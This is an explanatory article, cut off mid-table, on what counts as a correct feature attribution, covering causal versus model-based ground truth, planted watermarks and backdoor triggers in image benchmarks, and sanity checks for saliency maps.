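# What counts as a correct feature attribution: planted signals, model behaviour and causal effects as ground truth in tabular and image data

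## What is a feature attribution supposed to tell us?

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input to a machine-learning model matters. The inputs may be columns in a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, or the pixels of an image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists the main reasons people want these scores: to check a model and its training data for faults, to find unknown relationships in scientific data, and to find out what to change to get a different outcome.

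These purposes call for different information, but a single score can easily seem to serve them all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The attribution for one patient counts sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor might take the score for sneezing to mean that people with flu sneeze more than others, or that the model's output would fall if someone deleted sneezing from the patient's record. Neither reading implies that sneezing causes flu. Flu causes sneezing, so a patient who takes something to stop the sneezing still has flu.

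### Models, features and targets

A model is a function f that takes a list of features x₁, x₂, … and returns an output f(x). Training adjusts the function until its output comes close to a target Y, the real quantity or label the model is meant to predict. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a neural network predicts whether patients in critical care will die. The features include age and existing illnesses, and the target is whether the patient actually dies. The output is a number the network computes, and much confusion about attributions comes from mistaking this output for the target.

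The data-generating process is the mechanism that produces both the features and the target. For hospital data, it includes the biology of the disease and the habits of the staff who decide which tests to order. In a simulation, it may be a few lines of code.

A local attribution scores the features for one prediction, so age may get a high score for one patient and a low score for the next. A global attribution gives age a single score for the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature may matter a great deal overall but not in a particular case, and vice versa.

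### How the common methods compute their scores

The simplest method takes the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers, rating each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect a class's score. But the gradient only describes how the output changes close to the current input. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

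Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method starts from a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so with a baseline of 0 the single input above receives 1.

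Two other methods use the layers of a neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels, keeping the total constant. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so it is a family of methods. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds many small maps of where learned patterns occur. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some well-known networks.

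LIME (Ribeiro et al.) doesn't need access to the model's internals. It switches off random parts of an input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's score is the average change when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The calculation needs values for the features not yet revealed, and variants of SHAP differ in how they fill them in.

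Permutation importance is a global method. It shuffles one column of the data, which breaks the link between that feature and the other values in each row, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses the result as a ratio called model reliance. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the model's loss, and a value of 1 means that shuffling leaves the loss unchanged.

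### Why natural data come with no correct attribution

These methods often disagree when applied to the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026). In their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to choices inside the methods, such as the baseline or how an absent feature is treated, and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. Some methods may still be better than others, but ranking them requires knowing what the correct scores are.

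Ordinary datasets do not record how important each feature is. A table of hospital patients, for example, has a column for the outcome to check predictions against, but no column to check attributions against. One of the substitutes researchers have tried is to ask people to draw a box around the object in a photograph, then measure how much of the attribution falls inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. This test would count the leaf as an error, yet the network may well have used it, since an object's surroundings can be good evidence of what the object is. Experts can make the same mistake with medical data. Haufe and colleagues note that a model may exploit a real pattern that nobody has yet discovered, in which case an expert would reject a correct explanation.

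Another substitute is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the model's output drops. But the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that separated a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an artefact of the altered image, so they turned to axioms.

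Models that predict equally well can use different features. If a table records people's height in both centimetres and inches, one model may use only the first column and another only the second, and their predictions will be equally good. Fisher and colleagues show, more generally, how to compute the range of reliance on a feature across all models that predict nearly as well as the best. So the data and a model's accuracy do not determine which features it uses, let alone which attribution scores are correct.

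The solution is to construct data for which the correct attribution is known. To do that, we have to decide what question the attribution should answer, and that choice is hard to state without a few terms from causal inference.

### Confounders, colliders, suppressors and interventions

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the target. For example, warm weather increases both ice-cream sales and burglaries. A model could predict burglaries from ice-cream sales with some success, but banning ice cream would not reduce burglaries.

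A collider is a variable with two causes. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* repeats the standard example of a university that admits people who are good at academic work, at sport, or at both. The two abilities may be unrelated among applicants, but they correlate negatively among admitted students, because anyone who got in without being good at sport must be good at academic work. In general, once we know the value of a collider, learning about one of its causes also gives us information about the other.

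Suppressor variables are useful because of this effect. A suppressor is unrelated to the target, but it improves prediction because it lets the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so the same reading is stronger evidence of the disease in a young person than in an old one. A good model will therefore correct for age, even though age alone does not predict who has the disease.

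The last term distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Rain is more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(rain | barometer = low) is larger than P(rain). The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets the variable X to the value x from outside. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not change the weather, so P(rain | do(barometer = low)) is equal to P(rain). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) uses the same example to show how an intervention reveals the direction of causation, which here runs from the weather to the barometer.

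With this notation, *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's importance as its causal effect on the target, E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]. This is the difference in the average target between two settings of the feature, where every feature is scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper contrasts this effect with correlation, which shows whether a feature is associated with the target, SHAP, which shows whether it helps a model predict the target, and permutation importance, which shows how much a fitted model's accuracy depends on it. None of these three measures shows whether changing the feature would change the target.

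### An example with three features

A very small model is enough to make the definitions diverge. Let C, U and N be independent random variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = C + U

E = Y + N.

The target is Y, and the model receives C, E and N but not U. For example, Y could be the severity of an infection, C the dose of virus the patient took in, and U everything else that affects severity. E would then be the reading of a blood test that responds to the infection, and N the error of the test instrument, which the laboratory records. C is a cause of Y, and E is an effect of Y. E is also a collider, because Y and N both affect it, and N is a suppressor.

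The best predictor is f = E − N, which subtracts the known error from the reading and recovers Y exactly. It doesn't use C, because E already contains everything that C could contribute. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a pair of features with the same structure as E and N, one holding signal plus noise and the other the noise alone. The example here adds C, a true cause that the model ignores.

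If important features are those associated with the target, then C and E are important and N is not. Y has variance 2 and E has variance 3. The covariance with Y is 1 for C and 2 for E, so their correlations with Y are 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. N is independent of Y, so its correlation is 0.

The model uses features E and N. Raising E by 1 at the model's input raises the output by 1, raising N by 1 lowers it by 1, and changing C does nothing. Permutation importance identifies the same two features. Shuffling E raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 6, shuffling N raises it from 0 to 2, and shuffling C leaves it at 0. Adding N to E also improves the best linear prediction, reducing its mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.

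If the question is what causes the outcome, C is the only correct feature. A patient who takes in one more unit of virus becomes one unit sicker on average. On the scale used by Flaxman and colleagues, the contrast between C = −1 and C = +1 is 2, or 1.41 standard deviations of Y. Changing the test result or the instrument does not change the infection.

E also resembles a signal that a benchmark designer might plant in the data. To create a feature with a known link to the label, the designer can print a mark on the images of one class, perhaps with some exceptions. The mark is then a noisy copy of the label, as E is of Y. A benchmark built this way would count E as the correct answer.

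| Definition of importance | C | E | N | Important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0 | C and E |
| Change in the model's output when its input rises by 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | E and N |
| Change in the average target when someone raises the feature by 1 in the world | +1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Noisy copy of the label, like a planted mark | no | yes | no | E |

Each row gives a different list. An attribution that gives high scores to E and N and zero to C would be correct by the second row and wrong about every feature by the third.

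Changing a feature in the world can affect the output differently from changing its recorded value. If a technician knocks the instrument out of adjustment and N rises by 1, the reading E also rises by 1, so the output E − N stays the same. Editing the recorded value of N while leaving E alone does change the output. Haufe and colleagues make this observation about a nearly identical example and take it as a reason to doubt that a model "uses" such a feature in any simple sense. The reverse is true of C. Editing the recorded dose has no effect on the output, but a larger dose in the world makes the patient sicker, which raises the reading and therefore the prediction.

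### Two notions of ground truth

Ground truth is the answer that a benchmark treats as correct when it scores an attribution. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two notions of it. The first is the set of features responsible for the target in the data-generating process. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. An attribution's agreement with this second set is called faithfulness. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues base their own benchmark on the model's behaviour, whereas Wilming and colleagues start from the data and require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target.

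In the example, a different model would change only the second row of the table. Without access to N, the best linear predictor is (C + E)/2, which relies on C and E, so the correct answer about reliance changes. The correlations and causal effects stay the same because they do not depend on the model.

The literature on Shapley values uses the similar-sounding phrases "true to the model" and "true to the data". *ExplainerPFN* (2026) explains that they refer mainly to how a method fills in missing features. A method that is "true to the model" can use any combination of values, however implausible, while one that is "true to the data" uses only combinations that fit the data. Both kinds of method usually explain a model's output, so an attribution that is true to the data in this sense may still be incorrect about the target.

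Correctness based on the data-generating process can be defined in more than one way. In the example, the correct answer is C and E if a benchmark scores association, C alone if it scores causation, and E alone if it scores the recovery of a planted mark.

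## Do attribution methods find a signal planted in an image?

Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. The centre sees more patients with cancer, so a model trained on X-rays from both places may learn to use the timestamp to predict cancer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to explain what attributions are for. Developers who already suspect the timestamp can compare the model's output with and without it, but they need attributions to find artefacts that nobody has thought of. A benchmark designer can test how well attributions do this by planting an artefact and checking whether the attribution highlights it.

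A correct attribution should highlight a planted signal only if the model uses it, so the designer has to make sure that it does. A model trained on X-rays with a planted timestamp may still diagnose cancer from the tissue, and an attribution that leaves out the timestamp would then be right.

### Forcing the model to use the signal

In a task with two classes, Zhou and colleagues keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a step they call label reassignment. A model that ignores the planted signal can use only the original content. Even if it identifies the original class every time, its expected accuracy is r if it predicts that class and 1 − r if it predicts the other. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r), which is 80% for r = 0.8 and 50% for r = 0.5.

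Next they alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. A model can then beat the ceiling only by using the watermark or by luck. Luck is easy to rule out because, on 200 test images with a ceiling of 50%, a model that ignores the watermark has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy.

The effective region of an alteration is the set of pixels it changes. If the alteration has a random element, such as a watermark whose position varies within a rectangle, the region covers every place where it could appear. The joint effective region is the union of the effective regions of all alterations used for any class, so no pixel outside it carries planted information.

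The score for an attribution is the share of its total that falls inside a region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i. The formula takes absolute values, so evidence against a class counts as much as evidence for it.

### A watermark on one class

For example, with photographs of two similar species of tern and r = 0.5, a coin flip decides whether each photograph gets the positive or the negative label, so the species doesn't help predict the label. Each positive photograph then gets a watermark somewhere inside a fixed rectangle. A model that classifies nearly all test photographs correctly must be using the watermark, so Attr% for the rectangle should be close to 100%. If the rectangle covers a tenth of the image, randomly scattered attribution scores would give an Attr% of about 10%.

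Here the two notions of ground truth from the previous section agree, because the watermark is the only feature associated with the label and the only one an accurate model can rely on. But the watermark does not cause the label. The coin flip decided the label before the watermark was added, so stamping a negative photograph would not make it positive.

Half of the photographs have no watermark. The model can only determine that the watermark is missing by using the rectangle, so the empty rectangle is the correct attribution for these photographs.

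The region has to be a union over the classes for the same reason. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty. An attribution highlighting the top edge would then describe the model correctly, but a benchmark that counted only the bottom watermark as correct for negative images would score it as wrong.

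### What Zhou and colleagues found

The experiment used bird species that an earlier model often confused, with 1,200 photographs of each from Flickr. The five alterations, which imitated accidents of data collection, were blur around the edges, dimming in the centre, a colour shift in a stripe, random noise in a stripe, and a watermark. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration, with r = 0.5. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the analysis used only those.

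They tested five attribution methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the joint effective region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. This was clearly better than the 40% expected from random scores, but almost a third of its attribution went to pixels that could not have helped the model.

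Results also depended on the type of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect the watermark and defaults to "negative" when it finds none. LIME has further difficulty with absence because it can hide a watermark but cannot add a missing one.

Three further experiments tested whether attributions change when they should:

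- **Accuracy.** As training proceeds and accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a steady increase in Attr%. For the other combinations the trend was weak or noisy.
- **Visibility.** The researchers varied the strength of each alteration, for instance the font size of the watermark, while keeping its region the same. Attr% rose consistently with visibility only for SHAP on watermarks. This is an awkward strength, because people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.
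- **Competing evidence.** When r is above 0.5, the bird also helps to predict the label, and the correct split is less obvious.

In the last experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value as a standard, dividing accuracy between the altered region and the rest of the image. With neither part, accuracy is 0.5. A perfect model reaches 1 with the altered region, whether or not it also has the rest. With the rest alone, it reaches some value a, which is at most r. Averaged over the two orders of adding the parts, the altered region contributes ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − a)]. The total gain is 0.5, so the region's share is 1.5 − a, or at least 1.5 − r. The region should therefore receive all the attribution at r = 0.5 and at least half at r = 1. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as r rose, and the gradient followed the predicted range on images with the watermark. Neither pattern appeared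 for the other alterations. For SHAP, this mismatch is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because SHAP divides the model's output for one image, not its accuracy over many images.

The main result has a similar gap, because high accuracy shows only that the bird rarely changes the network's decision. The bird may still shift the output score that an attribution explains. Zhou and colleagues consider only decisions when they argue that such distractions are small. Some of the attribution outside the region could therefore be correct, so an Attr% slightly below 100% need not be a fault. Shifts in the score are a less likely explanation when a method, applied to the same network, finds the watermark when it is present but misses the empty rectangle when the watermark is absent.

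### Earlier benchmarks with objects and backgrounds

Two earlier benchmarks planted signals without changing the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. On scenes without objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object matters more to the object network, so an attribution method should score it higher for that network than for the scene network. The test requires only this comparison, not a measure of exactly how much the object matters to either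 network.

Yang and Kim trained another set of ten networks to name scenes, varying how much a dog helped. For the first network, a dog appeared in every image of bamboo forests and in no other scene. For the second it appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten, where it no longer helped to tell scenes apart. Removing the dog cut the first network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, but the last network's only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed the decline in its importance across the networks, while the other pixel-level methods' scores changed much less. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, outlined the dog's edges for every network.

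Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until a network gave almost the same output with and without it. Most methods still assigned much more attribution to that part of the image when the dog was there, in over 80% of cases. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions, but the gradient did poorly at distinguishing the object network from the scene network. A method's rank therefore depended on which kind of error the test measured.

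In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used the background as the planted signal instead of the object. They placed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal. They then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

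The first reference gave all the importance to the background, and 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. The second reference weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this reference, and one of the two SmoothGrad variants scored highest, at 0.98. Because the second reference includes the method's own output, a high score mainly shows that adding the animal changed the map very little, and does not show that the map was right.

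Zhou and colleagues object that networks in both benchmarks could succeed without the planted feature. They trained a network on the images of birds and dogs and found it accurate on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was sufficient, but not whether the network also used the animal. If it did, a map that attributes the prediction only to the background is wrong. Similarly, a network can identify Yang and Kim's scenes from the scene itself, no matter how well the dog predicts the label. Cutting out an object causes another problem, because the hole keeps the object's shape, so the background pixels around a missing dog are still good evidence of a dog.

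Yang and Kim's own measurements partly address this objection. Accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 19 points without the dog, which suggests that the first network did use it. But the network still recognised 78% of the forests, so the correct share of attribution for the dog is unknown. Label reassignment with r = 0.5 removes this uncertainty by making the original content useless for predicting the label. However, this makes the task artificial, since a real artefact usually appears alongside other features that also predict the label.

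### Signals that the user does not know about

In all these tests, the designer knows where the signal is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions would alert someone to a signal they did not already know about, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset.

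To check that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images it had assigned to other classes and counted how often it switched to the planted class. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This tests the trained network directly, so they didn't have to infer from the training data what it had learned.

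They then used SSIM to compare attribution maps in three ways:

- **Known signal.** For an image with the signal, how similar is the spurious network's map to an ideal map that highlights only the signal? A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** For an image without the signal, how similar are the maps of the spurious and normal networks? A high value is bad, because the map contains no hint of the defect.
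- **False alarm.** For an image with the signal, how similar are the maps of the normal and spurious networks? A high value is bad, because the normal network appears to rely on a signal that it ignores. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map directly.

The results for X-rays of hands were as follows.

| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
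|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag when the image contained it, and also found the stripes. None found the blur, even though the networks relied on it just as heavily. Blur covers a wide area and has no sharp edges, so this result is consistent with Zhou's experiment, where the methods had trouble with anything other than a watermark.

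The false alarms are more worrying. For pictures of dogs, a normal network's gradient map scored 0.76 against the ideal map, while the map of a network that relied on the tag scored 0.71. A person looking at the two maps would conclude that both networks use the tag, although only one does. SSIM may exaggerate the problem because it compares whole images, so two maps that are dark almost everywhere can score as similar even if they disagree about the tag. But *Feature salience* (2026), a later study with control conditions, also found that watermarks attract attribution whether or not training made them useful.

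The results for images without the signal are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the methods, the similarity between the spurious network's maps and the normal network's was only 0.2 to 0.4, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. This difference would be of little use in practice, because somebody checking a single network has no normal copy to compare it with, and no map can point to a tag that is not in the image.

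A study with 200 participants supports the conclusion more directly. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and some were warned about possible spurious signals. For the spurious network, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, with or without the warning. The maps made people less confident but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names in advance. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had found similar uncertainty among 54 participants, some of whom recommended a network that relied on backgrounds even though most said the map did not highlight what they expected.

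Based on the 2022 results, Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion. Someone who suspects a visible artefact should compute the attribution on images that contain it, for the class it would favour.

### Backdoors and newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks add detail to these findings without overturning them. Several use a backdoor, a trigger pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer whatever else the image shows. The designer creates it by stamping the trigger on some training images and changing their labels to that answer. If the network labels a photograph of a harvester "tench" once a yellow square is added to the corner, the square must have outweighed the harvester. This is better evidence that the network relies on the planted mark than a test in which the mark and the rest of the image indicate the same label.

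Before Zhou's benchmark, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, built 36 networks with backdoors and drew a box around the area that each of seven attribution methods marked as most important. Six of the seven failed to highlight the whole trigger. The methods' ranking changed with the network. For a trigger 60 pixels wide in the corner, Grad-CAM's box overlapped least with the trigger's true box on VGG-16 (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) and most on ResNet-50 (0.74).

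In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared nine methods on three datasets. They measured how many of the trigger's pixels were among the highest-scoring. They also replaced the highest-scoring pixels with pixels from the clean original and checked whether the backdoor stopped working. Using clean pixels avoids most of the unnatural images that removal tests create. Gradient-based methods did best on a set of small photographs, and methods related to Integrated Gradients did best on traffic signs. More visible triggers were no easier to locate, in line with Zhou's result.

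The ranking depended partly on settings that users seldom think about. Gradient-based methods located the trigger better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of the attribution scores. Many methods also did better when they explained the network's raw class scores rather than the probabilities computed from them. A benchmark that uses one setting for every method may therefore underrate the methods that work better with a different one.

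The results of a small test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) look much more favourable. Every training image of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top-left corner, and no image of a cat did. The network's accuracy was 98% on test images with the marker and 63% on those without it, so it had learned the shortcut. On images with the marker, the peak of the gradient map fell on the marker 96% of the time and the peak of Grad-CAM 100% of the time. These results are compatible with the average of 69% for SHAP in Zhou's experiment because the two tests measure different things. A map can have its highest point on the marker and still spread most of its total attribution elsewhere in the image.

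The same test shows that a method can sometimes locate where a marker is missing. On images without the marker, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time, against 56% for the gradient. This is correct by Zhou's definition, but it may not help a user much, since the map highlights an ordinary corner without showing what is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes this limitation in a network that learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and misclassified many sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause from one of these mistakes, but tracing the error back to the training images did, because the patch was visible there.

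Measuring false alarms requires a network that is known to ignore the signal. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trains such a network on skin images with no trace of a microscope lens. The network cannot have learned to use the lens as a shortcut, so the correct importance of the lens is zero even when it appears in the test images. This benchmark scores whole concepts rather than pixels, but the same control would work for an attribution map.

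Researchers have made some progress on signals that the user does not know about. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors trained to distinguish attribution maps of clean networks from those of backdoored ones. The detectors can then classify a new network without information about its trigger. Maps from backdoored networks often show unusual importance around the trigger. This approach requires a collection of networks known to be clean or compromised, which a developer with one suspicious model does not have. It may also fail for networks that locate or outline objects, because their triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the map.

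Another approach, SpRAy, groups a single network's attribution maps in the hope that images classified by a shortcut will end up together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested it on tissue images where the intended shortcut was a colour difference between hospitals. A few images, all in the same class, happened to have a black bar across them. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar and missed the colour difference.

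## Does a highlighted signal show that the model relies on it?

One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) computed LRP heatmaps for a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For one picture of a horse, the heatmap was strongest in the lower left corner, which contained the photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

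The tag is bright and has sharp edges, so a method that highlights anything bright or sharp would have produced the same heatmap whether or not the classifier used the tag. This case is therefore not proof that attributions show what a model has learned, though people often cite it as such. Ruling out this explanation requires a control, such as a similar classifier trained on pictures where the tag is equally common in every class. If the method highlights the tag for that classifier too, the highlighting is not evidence of a shortcut. It also helps to compute the heatmap for the same picture without the tag, and to compare the original heatmap with the output of an edge filter, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

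Lapuschkin and colleagues had only a partial control, a neural network trained for the same task. Its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. But the horse classifier was a different kind of model, based on statistics of small image patches, and they used different LRP rules for the two models. The heatmaps could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the tag.

Their better evidence came from editing the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's prediction changed from car to horse. These edits demonstrate the shortcut independently of the heatmap, which only suggested what to edit. Such suggestions are less useful if heatmaps often highlight things that the model ignores.

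### Maps that survive a random network

A year earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them.

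Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however many layers were random, and were among the maps that looked most like the output of an edge filter. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking took the signs of the scores into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that a bird's outline also persisted in LRP maps.

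Adebayo and colleagues explain how a map can show the image instead of the model. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. A black pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the network has learned. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape in the map even if the gradients are random.

The other reason concerns edges. Take a network that slides a single 3-by-3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

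∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1.

Here a is 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, a is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, a changes from one position to the next and the gradient changes with it, so the edge shows up in the map even if w is random.

Researchers still use this check, but its results need careful interpretation. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifier layer was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. Randomising the whole network reduced these correlations to 0.26 and 0.18. A high correlation after randomising only the final layer is weak evidence against a method, because the lower layers still contain what they learned. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a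 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high for similar reasons.

An attribution map that looks like an edge map may still show what the network relies on, because the network may use an object's outline. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble edge maps, but the areas they select overlapped by only 4% with those selected for a random network.

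The randomisation check is also a weak test, and Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient. Randomisation destroys everything a network has learned, whereas a map can reveal a shortcut only if it responds to that shortcut in particular.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues ran the control that was missing from the horse case. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a light, translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks.

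For each version, they trained networks on five random splits of the data, with five random initialisations per split, then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) in percent. This is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
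|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They performed best when it indicated a dog and lost 13 points when it did not.

The researchers computed attributions for each test picture with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), a gradient-based version of SHAP, and two variants of LRP (ε and αβ). To measure the watermark's relative importance, they divided the average absolute score of its pixels by the average over the whole picture. This equals Attr% divided by the watermark's share of the picture. The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, so a relative importance of 2 means it receives 24% of the attribution.

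The paper gives four possible explanations for a high score, but allows that the cause may be something else or a mixture.

| What drives the score | Expected relative importance of the watermark |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | Much higher for confounded networks than for the others, and similar on pictures with and without the watermark, because its absence is informative too |
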